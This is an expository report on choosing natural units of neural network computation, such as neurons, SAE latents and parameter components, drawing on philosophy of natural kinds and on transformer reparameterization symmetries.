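# Criteria for natural units of neural network computation: compression, modularity and universality

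## What a unit of network computation is, and why the choice is open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. A training algorithm changes these parameters a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it from the parameters. To do this, they have to divide the network into parts that they can study one at a time. Each part is a unit of the network's computation, and a complete division of a network or one of its layers into units is a decomposition. Researchers currently use at least seven kinds of unit, and they disagree about which, if any, belong to the network itself and which reflect only the analyst's tools.

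### What a complete record contains

The network's adjustable numbers are called weights, and they are stored in rectangular tables, or matrices. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, and the next layer does the same to the first layer's output. The intermediate lists of numbers are called activations. One common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The layers need a nonlinear function between them because multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying once by their product, so a deep network without nonlinearity would be equivalent to a single layer.

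Most language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a transformer as a series of modules that all read from and add to one running vector, the residual stream. Attention modules carry information from one word position to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately, and compute

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

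where $h$ is the residual stream at that position, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. A small example is the model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took apart in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It has 67 million weights and four layers. According to the online edition of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, its residual stream is 768 numbers wide and each of its MLPs has 3,072 neurons.

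Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation on any input, but these numbers don't mark where one part of the network ends and the next begins. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares this to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the weights correspond to the binary code and the activations to the computer's memory. The engineer can see all of the memory but must work out how to divide it into variables before an instruction such as "y = x + 5" means anything.

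Two-dimensional cases are enough to show the difficulty. Take a layer with two neurons whose activations are 3 and 1. The pair is a sum of two pieces in more than one way:

$$(3,1) = 3\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) = 2\,(1,1) + 1\,(1,-1).$$

Both sums are exact. Weights have the same freedom. The matrix that leaves every two-dimensional vector unchanged splits into simple pieces like this,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

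or equally well like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a whole network's weights form a single vector in a space with millions of dimensions, and that this vector has no obvious division into parts.

### Neurons, and why they respond to unrelated things

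The most obvious candidate for a unit is the neuron, a single position in a layer's list of activations. One reason to treat neurons as units is that ReLU and similar functions act on each neuron separately, which sets the neuron axes in an MLP's hidden layer apart from all other directions. Interpretability researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since no operation there singles out individual positions. Some neurons are also easy to interpret. Olah mentions neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves and others that detect cars.

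Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, describe six neurons in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B that, after the article "an", favour words starting with a vowel. They tested these neurons by ablation, which means removing or weakening a unit and seeing what changes in the output. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", they set the six neurons to zero and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which is zero when two probability distributions agree. The median was 4.99, while ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. They then kept the six, together with four general-purpose neurons that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, and removed all the others in those layers, more than 86,000 of them. The median divergence was only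 0.053. However, removing any one of the six does almost no damage, so the unit here could be either the neuron or the group.

Many neurons are much harder to read because they respond to several patterns. These neurons are called polysemantic. In the image classifier ResNet50, one neuron responds strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks (Dreyer and colleagues, cited in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, 2026). Geva and colleagues examined neurons in a small language model in 2020 and found that they fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

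A neuron can come to respond to several concepts for various reasons, some of them fairly harmless. One is the wording of the text. A neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may only be responding to the word "bank", and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) presents evidence that much apparent mixing of concepts is of this kind. Another possible reason is noise during training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists the hypothesis that this noise spreads one feature over several neurons as a form of redundancy. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Features can also lie at an angle to the neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with two features that each have their own neuron and rotates both features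 by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but no information is lost and the features remain as separate as before.

The most influential explanation is superposition. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. Researchers usually measure the overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$.

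The smallest example, which Shi and colleagues work through, has two features and one dimension. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently, and suppose the network stores only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. It can read the first feature back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. This fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. They then cancel, so $h = 0$ and both are read as 0. If $p = 0.01$, the expected squared error is $2p^2 = 0.0002$. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing zero for the other would give an error of $p = 0.01$, fifty times as much. So when features are rare, training can be expected to find something like the shared arrangement. The ReLU is essential, because a purely linear readout recovers at most half the variance of each feature, however rare they are.

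Three features fit into two dimensions in a similar way, at 120 degrees to one another, so each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. When one feature is active, the readouts for the other two are negative and ReLU sets them to zero. When all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that input from an empty one. A layer that stores features this way has more features than neurons, so at least some neurons must help represent several features.

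None of this rules out neurons as units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. But superposition persuaded many researchers to look for units elsewhere.

### Units that cut across neurons

One alternative is a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted mixture of neurons. The best-known example comes from word2vec, a 2013 method that turns words into vectors. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* notes that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender. In chat models, adding or subtracting a certain direction in the residual stream makes the model more or less likely to refuse a request.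 Barez and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since other, undiscovered structures may also matter for refusal.

Some quantities need more than one direction, and the natural candidate for them is a subspace, such as a plane inside a higher-dimensional space. For example, Shilov and colleagues report that Feucht and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for subspaces that causally affect arithmetic and traced them to 28 neurons in layer 18. The same neurons also perform the addition in questions about months, weekdays and hours. They fall into groups that track numbers with different periods. Repeating numbers fit naturally on a circle, which lies in a plane, and any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane describes the circle equally well.

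A researcher who does not know in advance what to look for can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Suppose one latent is for French text and another is for dogs. On a French sentence about a dog, the SAE might rewrite the activation as 2 times the French direction plus 1.5 times the dog direction, with every other latent at zero. Real dictionaries are large, with up to 16 million latents for one layer of GPT-4, and *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) notes that at scale they contain abstract concepts that hold across languages.

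SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. The analyst also chooses the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent. For example, the dog latent might split into one for dogs in stories and one for dogs in veterinary advice. Researchers call this feature splitting. It has no obvious stopping point, because a large enough dictionary could hold a separate latent for every example in the training data.

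A transcoder is also a sparse dictionary, but it reproduces a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it is given. For example, one of a transcoder's latents could detect the article "an" in an MLP's input and add a vector to the output that favours words beginning with a vowel. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders for their small language model and replaced all four of its MLPs with them at once to measure how much worse the model became at predicting text.

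Attention layers are divided into heads, each with its own matrices for deciding which earlier positions to draw on and what to copy from them. Induction heads are the standard example. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a text and "Ada" comes up again, two heads working together make the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next. The first marks each word with the word that came before it, and the second uses these marks to find what followed "Ada" last time. Not everyone counts a head as a unit. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count neurons, directions and SAE latents as individual units but not attention heads, because they want each unit's activation to be a single number.

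The candidates so far are activations, ways of rewriting activations, or modules of the architecture. A parameter component is instead a piece of the weights. It is a vector with one entry for every weight in the network, and all the components sum to the original weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single such vector implements it. Removing that vector should not change the output on inputs where the fact plays no role.

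In practice, researchers build components out of subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix, like the pieces in the two-by-two example above. *Paper Summary*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a subcomponent that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ":(" and "=)". Goodfire's researchers edited it to push the model towards the letter "o", and the model then predicted a shocked face for every emoticon. Most of the subcomponents they found in the matrices that control attention have some weight in every head. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the architecture's division into heads may not match how computation is divided within the layer.

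### Why accuracy does not choose among them

Accuracy rules out some decompositions of a network. Bushnaq and colleagues recount, in the online edition of their paper, that when researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with the 16-million-latent SAE, the result predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after about 10% of its training. But many decompositions are exact, so accuracy alone can't determine which to use. Braun and colleagues write that a neuron-by-neuron description is a perfectly accurate account of a network's behaviour, but they reject it because it is needlessly long, its parts are polysemantic, and it "fails to carve the network at its joints". Treating the entire network as a single component is also perfectly accurate, but explains nothing.

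Experiments only partly narrow the choice of unit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence about a model's internals usually identifies a class of explanations that fit it equally well, but doesn't determine which of them to choose. An SAE with low error shows that a sparse description of the activations exists, but not that it is the only one.

Researchers want something more than accuracy, but it is hard to say exactly what. Olah's example is that a "car detector" seems to be a proper part of an image classifier in a way that a "car and cat detector" does not, although both are valid functions of the image. Braun and colleagues try to turn this intuition into three requirements: the components should sum to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed on any input, and each should involve as little machinery as possible. The first requirement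 is a strict form of accuracy, and the other two go beyond it. They think a set of components that met all three would deserve to be called the network's mechanisms, but they allow that a network may have no such mechanisms.

Philosophers have a similar debate about natural kinds, groupings that reflect the structure of the world and not only the interests of those who classify. For neural networks, researchers have put forward five criteria:

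- Invariance under reparameterization: a unit should stay the same when someone changes the weights or internal coordinates in a way that leaves the network's input-output function as it was.
- Causal modularity: units should be parts that one can change or remove separately, each with its own effect.
- Sparse interaction: each unit should affect, or depend on, only a few others.
- Short description length: the units should allow the shortest statement, in bits, of a model of the network and then of the data given that model.
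- Recurrence: the same units should turn up when researchers analyse one network again with another seed or setting (repeatability), and when they analyse networks trained separately (universality).

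## What makes a division natural and not conventional

Philosophers have debated natural kinds since the nineteenth century, when William Whewell and John Stuart Mill tried to say how a natural classification differs from an artificial one. John Venn, who built on their work, introduced the term "natural kind" in 1866. Khalidi (*Natural Kinds*, 2023) thinks the word "natural" was a poor choice, because it suggests that things people make can't form kinds. Mill and Whewell meant to contrast natural groupings with arbitrary ones. On that reading, a neural network can have natural units even though engineers built it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) classes interpretability as a natural science, though its objects are artificial and abstract.

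### Groupings that support predictions

Khalidi counts atoms of uranium-238 and flowering plants as kinds, but not atoms of elements whose English names begin with "b" or plants with pink flowers. Mill wrote that groups based on real kinds "do not depend upon an arbitrary choice of the naturalist". But sharing a real property isn't enough to make a kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), Mill observed that white objects don't form one. They have little in common besides being white, whereas samples of beryllium share a melting point, a density and much else. Mill thought a kind should have an inexhaustible supply of further properties, while Charles Sanders Peirce, according to Khalidi, thought one was enough.

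W. V. Quine tied kinds to similarity in 1969, holding that the members of a kind resemble one another in the relevant respects. This requires a way to tell which respects are relevant, since any two things are alike in some respect. Barium and boron, for example, have names that start with the same letter. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, note that Quine treated similarity and naturalness as variants of one notion and never found a satisfying analysis of either.

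Nelson Goodman approached the problem through prediction, calling a category projectible if what we learn from some of its members extends to others. In Khalidi's more exact version, a predicate $P$ is projectible relative to a predicate $Q$ if and only if we can legitimately infer "x is Q" from "x is P". For example, we can infer "x melts at 1560 K" from "x is beryllium", but we can infer only trivialities from "x has a mass of 1 kg", such as that x has a mass under 2 kg.

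Goodman's example shows how hard it is to say which predicates are projectible. Given some future time $t$, a thing is "grue" if it is examined before $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald not examined before $t$ would be green according to the first generalization and blue according to the second.

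"Grue" mentions a time and "green" doesn't, but this difference depends on which words we start with. Suppose we also define "bleen" as blue before $t$ and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" contrived. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, whose work Scholz and Vosgerau criticise, represents concepts as regions in a geometric space and requires natural ones to be convex, so that anything lying between two members is also a member. Green is convex, while grue splits into two separate regions at time $t$. However, a contrived concept can also be convex if the axes are chosen to suit it, so we would still have to justify the choice of space. Khalidi suspects that Goodman's challenge, in its most general form, has no satisfactory answer.

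David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, as a fact about the world and not about human psychology. One of his reasons came from his account of the laws of nature, which he took to be the axioms of the system that describes the world most simply and informatively. This account fails if any vocabulary is allowed, because we could introduce a predicate $F$ that is true of all things in worlds exactly like ours and of nothing elsewhere. "Everything is $F$" would then be a complete theory of the universe in three words. Lewis therefore measured simplicity only in a vocabulary of natural properties. Using short descriptions to pick out a network's units raises the same difficulty, since the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

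### Causes and clusters

Richard Boyd offered an explanation of why some categories are projectible. He held that a kind is a "homeostatic property cluster", a set of properties that tend to occur together because some causal process keeps them together. Dogs, for example, tend to have four legs, two eyes and one mouth because of common descent and shared patterns of development. A three-legged dog is still a dog because no single property is essential.

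Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015), in *Scientific kinds*, object that the theory leaves out kinds that scientists use and lets in kinds that scientists reject. Their main example of an omission is species as microbiologists define them. Microbiologists first build a family tree from a stable genetic marker, then usually require about 70% similarity in a DNA comparison, and then check as many observable traits as they can. They assume nothing about what causes the similarity, and they have no theoretical reason for the 70% threshold, which is just where genetic and observable similarity tend to coincide. Ereshefsky and Reydon attribute the wrongly included kinds to the theory's emphasis on similarity. Reptiles, for example, resemble one another partly because of shared ancestry, but biologists no longer count them as a natural kind, because crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards.

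Khalidi cites the reply that microbiologists who use the microbial scheme call it pragmatic themselves, so it may never have aimed to identify real kinds. Ereshefsky and Reydon also give the example of genes, which is harder to dismiss and closer to neural networks. Molecular biologists classify genes partly by function. One stretch of DNA can contribute to several products, and several separate stretches can contribute to one, so no single cluster of structural properties defines the kind. Induction heads are also classified by function. A pair of attention heads belongs to that kind because of what it does with repeated text, regardless of its weights.

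Khalidi's own theory still defines kinds by their causal relations but doesn't require a single underlying mechanism. Kinds are nodes in causal networks, meaning properties or sets of properties that reliably cause many others. The theory can therefore include functional kinds such as male and female animals, even though chromosomes determine sex in humans and temperature often does in reptiles. It has trouble with fundamental physics, where no known cause explains why the electron has its particular mass, charge and spin together. It also allows a great many kinds, which Khalidi accepts.

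A more serious difficulty is that the same causal network may be drawn in several ways. Suppose property $P$ appears whenever $Q_1$ is present along with either $Q_2$ or $Q_3$. One graph might have a single node for "$Q_1$ with $Q_2$ or $Q_3$", and another might have separate nodes for the two combinations. Both are correct, but they give different numbers of kinds. An analyst deciding whether the real unit is one broad dog latent or several narrower ones may face the same problem. *Natural Kindness* (Slater, 2015) avoids some of these problems by leaving causes out and focusing on whether the cluster of properties is stable, so that finding some of them is good evidence for the rest.

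### Many natural divisions, or none

A domain may have several good classifications, a view John Dupré calls promiscuous realism. Gardeners call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies", but neither belongs to the botanical genus *Lilium*. Dupré considers the everyday and botanical groupings equally legitimate because both are grounded in real features of plants. Even within biology, different theories of classification divide organisms into different species. But pluralists still deny that every conceivable grouping is a natural kind, as Franklin-Hall (2015) stresses in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*.

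Weak conventionalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia defines it, is the view that our actual classifications are unlikely to match natural divisions, even if such divisions exist. Strong conventionalism is the view that no natural divisions exist. A weak conventionalist about SAE latents thinks the network may have real parts that current dictionaries miss and better tools could find, while a strong conventionalist thinks there are no such parts to find.

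A category can depend on people without being arbitrary. Khalidi's encyclopedia article *Natural Kinds* (2024) gives the example of marriage. Convention determines who counts as married, but in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, so the category supports predictions that go well beyond its definition. The category "round and green things" supports no such predictions. Similarly, a unit may be useful for prediction even if its definition depends partly on an analyst's choices.

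### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

If causes or mechanisms determine what the kinds are, then identifying kinds requires telling mechanisms apart. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into how we do this. For example, if two mechanisms underlie schizophrenia, Boyd's theory implies that psychiatrists should divide it into two disorders. But someone has to decide whether the two mechanisms are of the same type, how much detail to include when comparing them, and where each one ends. Craver thinks these decisions depend partly on what researchers want to explain.

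Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* examines several criteria that might seem to settle the boundaries without any such choice, and they have close counterparts in work on neural networks. One criterion uses visible physical boundaries, such as cell membranes, much as an analyst might use layers or attention heads. It fails because mechanisms cross these boundaries. Muscle contraction, for example, depends on neurotransmitters outside the muscle fibre's membrane. Another criterion, which goes back to Herbert Simon, places the boundary where interactions become weak, but someone then has to choose how weak is weak enough. Craver's own proposal is mutual manipulability, which counts something as part of a mechanism if changing the part changes the overall behaviour and changing the overall behaviour changes the part. Critics question whether this distinguishes a mechanism's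 parts from its mere causes.

Kaiser sets out a good defense of the view that boundaries are real. Researchers choose which phenomenon to explain, but once they have specified it precisely, the world determines which things contribute to it. William Bechtel rejects this defense and holds that scientists impose the boundaries.

Shilov and colleagues' experiment on the word "an" shows how far the answer applies to neural networks. Once the analyst defines the phenomenon as the preference for words beginning with a vowel, it is a matter of fact that six neurons, together with four general-purpose ones, reproduce most but not all of it. Even then, whether the mechanism consists of ten neurons or several hundred depends on how small a divergence the analyst demands.

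Kaiser distinguishes the components of a mechanism, which are defined relative to one behaviour, from the parts of a biological object, which are defined relative to everything the object characteristically does. The realist's answer leaves another gap because it identifies only components. Decomposing a whole network requires parts that serve for grammar, arithmetic and everything else the network does. The components for different behaviours may not provide such parts, because they may overlap or cut across one another.

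### Parts and kinds

Talk of "natural units" conflates the question of what parts a particular neural network has, which philosophers call a question of individuation, with the question of which types of part recur, which is about kinds. On Khalidi's account, a kind is a causal network that recurs, so the Andromeda Galaxy and the French Revolution are real but are not kinds. Similarly, a language model might contain a mechanism that only stores one telephone number. That mechanism would be a part of the model even if no other neural network had anything like it.

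A unit can also recur across networks without having clear boundaries. Researchers might find curve detectors in every image classifier they examine but be unable to say exactly where each one ends. Similarly, biologists can agree that many animals have hearts and still disagree about whether a certain blood vessel belongs to the heart.

Four of the five criteria are mainly about individuation. An analyst could apply invariance under reparameterization, causal modularity, sparse interaction and short description length even if only one network existed. Description length is also relevant to kinds, because a description gets shorter when one template covers many parts. Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it permits a more compact description of the data can apply to individuation or to kinds.

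Recurrence should be split into repeatability, which concerns whether two analyses of the same network find the same parts, and universality, which concerns whether the same kinds of parts appear in different networks. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) connects universality to realism, arguing that if networks discover real patterns, researchers should expect networks with different architectures to converge. That is reasonable for patterns in the world that the networks learn from, but convergence tells researchers less about the boundaries of any one network's parts. A failure to converge would not show that those parts are unreal, and convergence can have other causes, such as similar training data.

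### Three tests

Philosophers disagree about what naturalness is, but their positions suggest ways to check for it without settling the disagreement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophy can help researchers distinguish real empirical obstacles from "mere artifacts of explanatory schemes". This report uses three tests to draw that distinction.

A criterion passes the uniqueness test if it gives exactly one decomposition the best score among all those that reproduce the network accurately enough. Decompositions count as the same if they differ only trivially, such as in the order of the units or the scale on which their activations are measured.

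Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the criterion is that the two directions in the dictionary should require as few active units per input as possible. If the activations are (3,0), (2,0) and (0,1), the criterion selects the neuron axes, because each activation then needs only one unit, while any other pair of directions needs two for at least one activation. If the activations are (1,1), (2,2) and (1,−1), it selects the diagonals for the same reason. But if the activations are spread evenly around a circle, almost all of them need two units whichever pair of directions the analyst uses, so the criterion doesn't select any pair. Whether a criterion singles out one division can therefore depend on the network and the data as well as on the criterion.

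Uniqueness alone doesn't make a division natural, since sorting the chemical elements by the first letter of their names also gives exactly one classification. A lack of uniqueness is not a serious problem either, at least if the competing decompositions are nested. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are both uranium, and chemists don't have to choose between elements and isotopes. Feature splitting might be equally harmless if every latent in a large dictionary fitted inside a latent in a small one. Decompositions whose units cut across one another are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to speak of *the* parts of a network, though a pluralist like Dupré could accept several of them as real.

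A division passes the test of **independence** if it stays the same when the analyst's free choices change. Grouping elements by the first letter of their names fails this test, since potassium moves from P to K in German, where it is called *Kalium*. Its melting point is the same in both languages. In interpretability, the free choices include the random seed, the dictionary size, how strongly training penalises active latents, and the threshold below which an effect counts as zero. Independence differs from uniqueness because a criterion can select exactly one decomposition at every setting but a different one each time. For example, American and British butchers each have definite rules for cutting up a cow, but the two sets of rules produce different cuts.

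The 70% similarity threshold that microbiologists use to define species shows how a free choice can be harmless. Suppose all the pairs of microbes in a sample are either more than 85% or less than 50% similar. Any threshold between those figures then gives the same species, so the choice of 70% doesn't matter. If the similarities are instead spread evenly from 50% to 85%, the species depend on where the threshold is set.

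An analyst who studies arithmetic instead of grammar should expect to find different components, and this difference doesn't count against either set. A fair test of whether a division is natural therefore keeps the phenomenon fixed and varies everything else.

Units are **projectible** if they support predictions about new inputs, new interventions or new networks. The predictions have to concern something that the analyst did not use to find the unit. Khalidi (2024) gives an example from psychology. If researchers define intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, the test can't fail to measure it, so its success is uninformative. Similarly, we learn little from the fact that an SAE latent helps to reconstruct the activations it was trained on. It would be better evidence if we could use the latent to predict which sentences will activate it in a language missing from the training data,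 or what the model will write when someone switches the latent off. Successful predictions about new inputs and interventions are mostly evidence about the parts of one network, while successful predictions about other networks are evidence about kinds.

### A grue-like unit

An invented example shows why the third test is needed. Suppose an analyst studies a language model using only passages shorter than 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The analyst finds a latent that is active on French and inactive on German. Removing it makes the model worse at predicting French text but not German text, so the analyst calls it the French unit. A colleague using the same data says it tracks French before token 500 and German from token 500 onwards.

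| Input | French unit | Grue-like unit |
|---|---|---|
| French, token 100 | active | active |
| German, token 100 | inactive | inactive |
| French, token 600 | active | inactive |
| German, token 600 | inactive | active |

Both descriptions fit every observation, including the ablation. We can choose between them by running longer passages. If the latent is active on French at token 600, the colleague's description is wrong.

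The colleague can fall back on a position that is harder to refute, by defining a unit that switches at token 500 instead of claiming to have found one. Let $F$ and $G$ be the strengths of the model's French and German signals, and let $T$ be 1 before token 500 and 0 afterwards. Define

$$u = TF + (1-T)G, \qquad v = TG + (1-T)F.$$

The unit $u$ tracks French early and German late, and $v$ does the opposite. Suppose each also adds the matching direction to the reconstruction, so that $u$ contributes the French direction before token 500 and the German direction after it. Then $u$ and $v$ reconstruct the activations exactly as well as $F$ and $G$ do at every position. On text in one language, exactly one unit in each pair is active, so counting active units doesn't distinguish the pairs. The definitions also work equally well in reverse, just as "green" can be defined from "grue" and "bleen":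 $F = Tu + (1-T)v$.

$u$ lacks projectibility. Suppose an analyst learns from the first 499 tokens that when $u$ is active the model predicts words such as "le" and "la", and that removing $u$ damages its French. Both findings are false at token 600, where $u$ goes with "der" and "die" and removing it damages German. The analyst has to learn everything about $u$ again after the switch, whereas the same findings about $F$ still hold. There is also no reason to expect that another network, trained on other documents, would have a unit that changes at the same position.

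An ordinary SAE could not learn the grue-like unit $u$, because each of its latents has one fixed direction. But the analyst chose that restriction in advance and would still have to justify it. The test is also limited, because a latent that still tracks French at token 600 might switch at token 5,000, and no finite set of passages can rule out every such switch. Unlike Goodman's examiner of emeralds, however, interpretability researchers can inspect the weights to check whether any input to the unit depends on position.

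If every document in the training data changed from French to German at token 500, a network trained on it could well develop a unit $u$ that detects French before that token and German from then on. On new documents of the same type, $u$ would predict the network's behaviour better than a unit that detects French throughout. The definition of $u$ looks contrived, but whether $u$ is a bad unit depends on the network and its training data.

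## Invariance under reparameterization: units that do not depend on coordinates

Many different sets of weights compute the same function, and a training run produces only one of them. Two of these sets may differ only in their coordinates, as two maps of a city may differ only in which direction is up. The first criterion is that a real unit should appear in both.

The invariance requirement should cover only changes of coordinates, because two networks can compute the same function without sharing units. Similarly, two programs can sort every list correctly, one by merging shorter lists and the other by swapping neighbouring items, and we would not expect to find the steps of one inside the other.

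A quantity is invariant if it keeps its value when the coordinates change. A direction can't be invariant in this sense, because we write it as a list of numbers and those numbers depend on the axes. But it can be equivariant, which means that it moves along with the coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, require both properties. The procedure that finds a unit should be equivariant, and the conclusion that the analyst draws about the unit should be invariant. Write $T$ for a change of coordinates, $H$ for the network's activations, $U$ for the procedure and $C$ for the conclusion about a unit $u$. Then

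$$U(TH) = T\,U(H) \quad\text{and}\quad C(Tu) = C(u).$$

Suppose an analyst looks for a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. If every activation $h$ is replaced with $Ah + t$, the difference $v$ becomes $Av$ because $t$ cancels, so the procedure is equivariant. The conclusion that adding this vector makes the model refuse more often holds in both coordinate systems, but the conclusion that its fortieth entry is the largest may hold in only one.

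### Invariance as a mark of objectivity

The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote in *Symmetry* (1952) that objectivity means invariance under a group of transformations. The philosopher Robert Nozick developed the idea in *Invariances* (2001), arguing that a fact is more objective when it holds under a wider range of transformations. For example, a day at 20°C (68°F) is warmer than a day at 10°C (50°F) on both scales, but the ratio of the two temperatures depends on the scale, since it is 2 in Celsius and 1.36 in Fahrenheit.

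One objection is that the test needs a list of permitted transformations, and someone who doesn't yet know what is objective has no obvious way to choose them. If we allow any relabelling of temperatures that preserves their order, then "the step from 10 to 20 is the same size as the step from 20 to 30" is no longer objective. If we allow every one-to-one relabelling, then "warmer" is no longer objective either.

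For neural networks, the analyst doesn't entirely decide which changes a claim must hold under, because we can calculate which ones leave the network's function unchanged. Yao and colleagues require any claim about the function to hold under at least all of these. The analyst still chooses whether it should hold under others.

### The symmetries of a transformer

The simplest symmetry reorders the neurons in a layer. If $P$ is a matrix that shuffles the neurons of an MLP, replacing $W_1$, $b_1$ and $W_2$ with $PW_1$, $Pb_1$ and $W_2P^\top$ does not change the output, so the numbering of the neurons is arbitrary.

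A ReLU neuron also has an adjustable scale. For any $c > 0$, multiplying its input weights and offset by $c$ multiplies its activation by $c$, and dividing its output weights by $c$ cancels the change:

$$v\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b) = \frac{v}{c}\,\text{ReLU}(c\,w\cdot x + c\,b).$$

Networks with more neurons than they need have further symmetries, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) classifies. For instance, if two neurons have identical input weights, only the sum of their output weights affects the function. Output weights of 2 and 3 give the same function as 1 and 4, so the function doesn't determine how much each neuron contributes.

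Attention has much more freedom. To decide how strongly one position draws on another, a head computes a query $W_Q x$ for the first and a key $W_K y$ for the second, and multiplies them together to get a score. We can insert any invertible matrix $A$ between the two:

$$(AW_Q x)^\top (A^{-\top} W_K y) = x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y.$$

Doubling every query and halving every key is one case. Only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ affects the scores.

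Many language models restrict this freedom by using rotary position encoding (RoPE), which groups a head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the word's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on $W_Q^\top R(\tau) W_K$, where $R(\tau)$ is the rotation for two words a distance $\tau$ apart. Yao and colleagues show that $A$ can then only rotate each pair and scale both of its coordinates equally. In a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in $A$ from 4,096 to 64. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that no other query-key symmetries exist, and that RoPE does not restrict the corresponding freedom between a head's value and output matrices. Some models also normalize their queries and keys, which typically leaves only a choice of sign for each pair, according to *WUSH-KV* (2026).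 *FPTQuant* (2025) uses the freedom that remains under RoPE to store a model's numbers in fewer bits.

Finally, we can rotate the whole residual stream. We multiply every matrix that writes to it by a rotation $R$, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse rotation. The type of normalization layer determines which rotations are possible. RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its typical size, allows all of them once we move its learned gains into the neighbouring matrices. LayerNorm also subtracts the average entry, so it allows only rotations that fix the direction (1, 1, ..., 1). Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, applied five such rotations to each of five small language models. On the verification prompts, all 25 rotated models chose the same output tokens as the originals.

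### Rotating two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons and no nonlinearity has the hidden state $(1, 0)$ on some input. Its output weights are $(3, 1)$, so the output is 3. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the hidden state to about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and the output weights to about $(1.41, 2.83)$, but the output is still 3.

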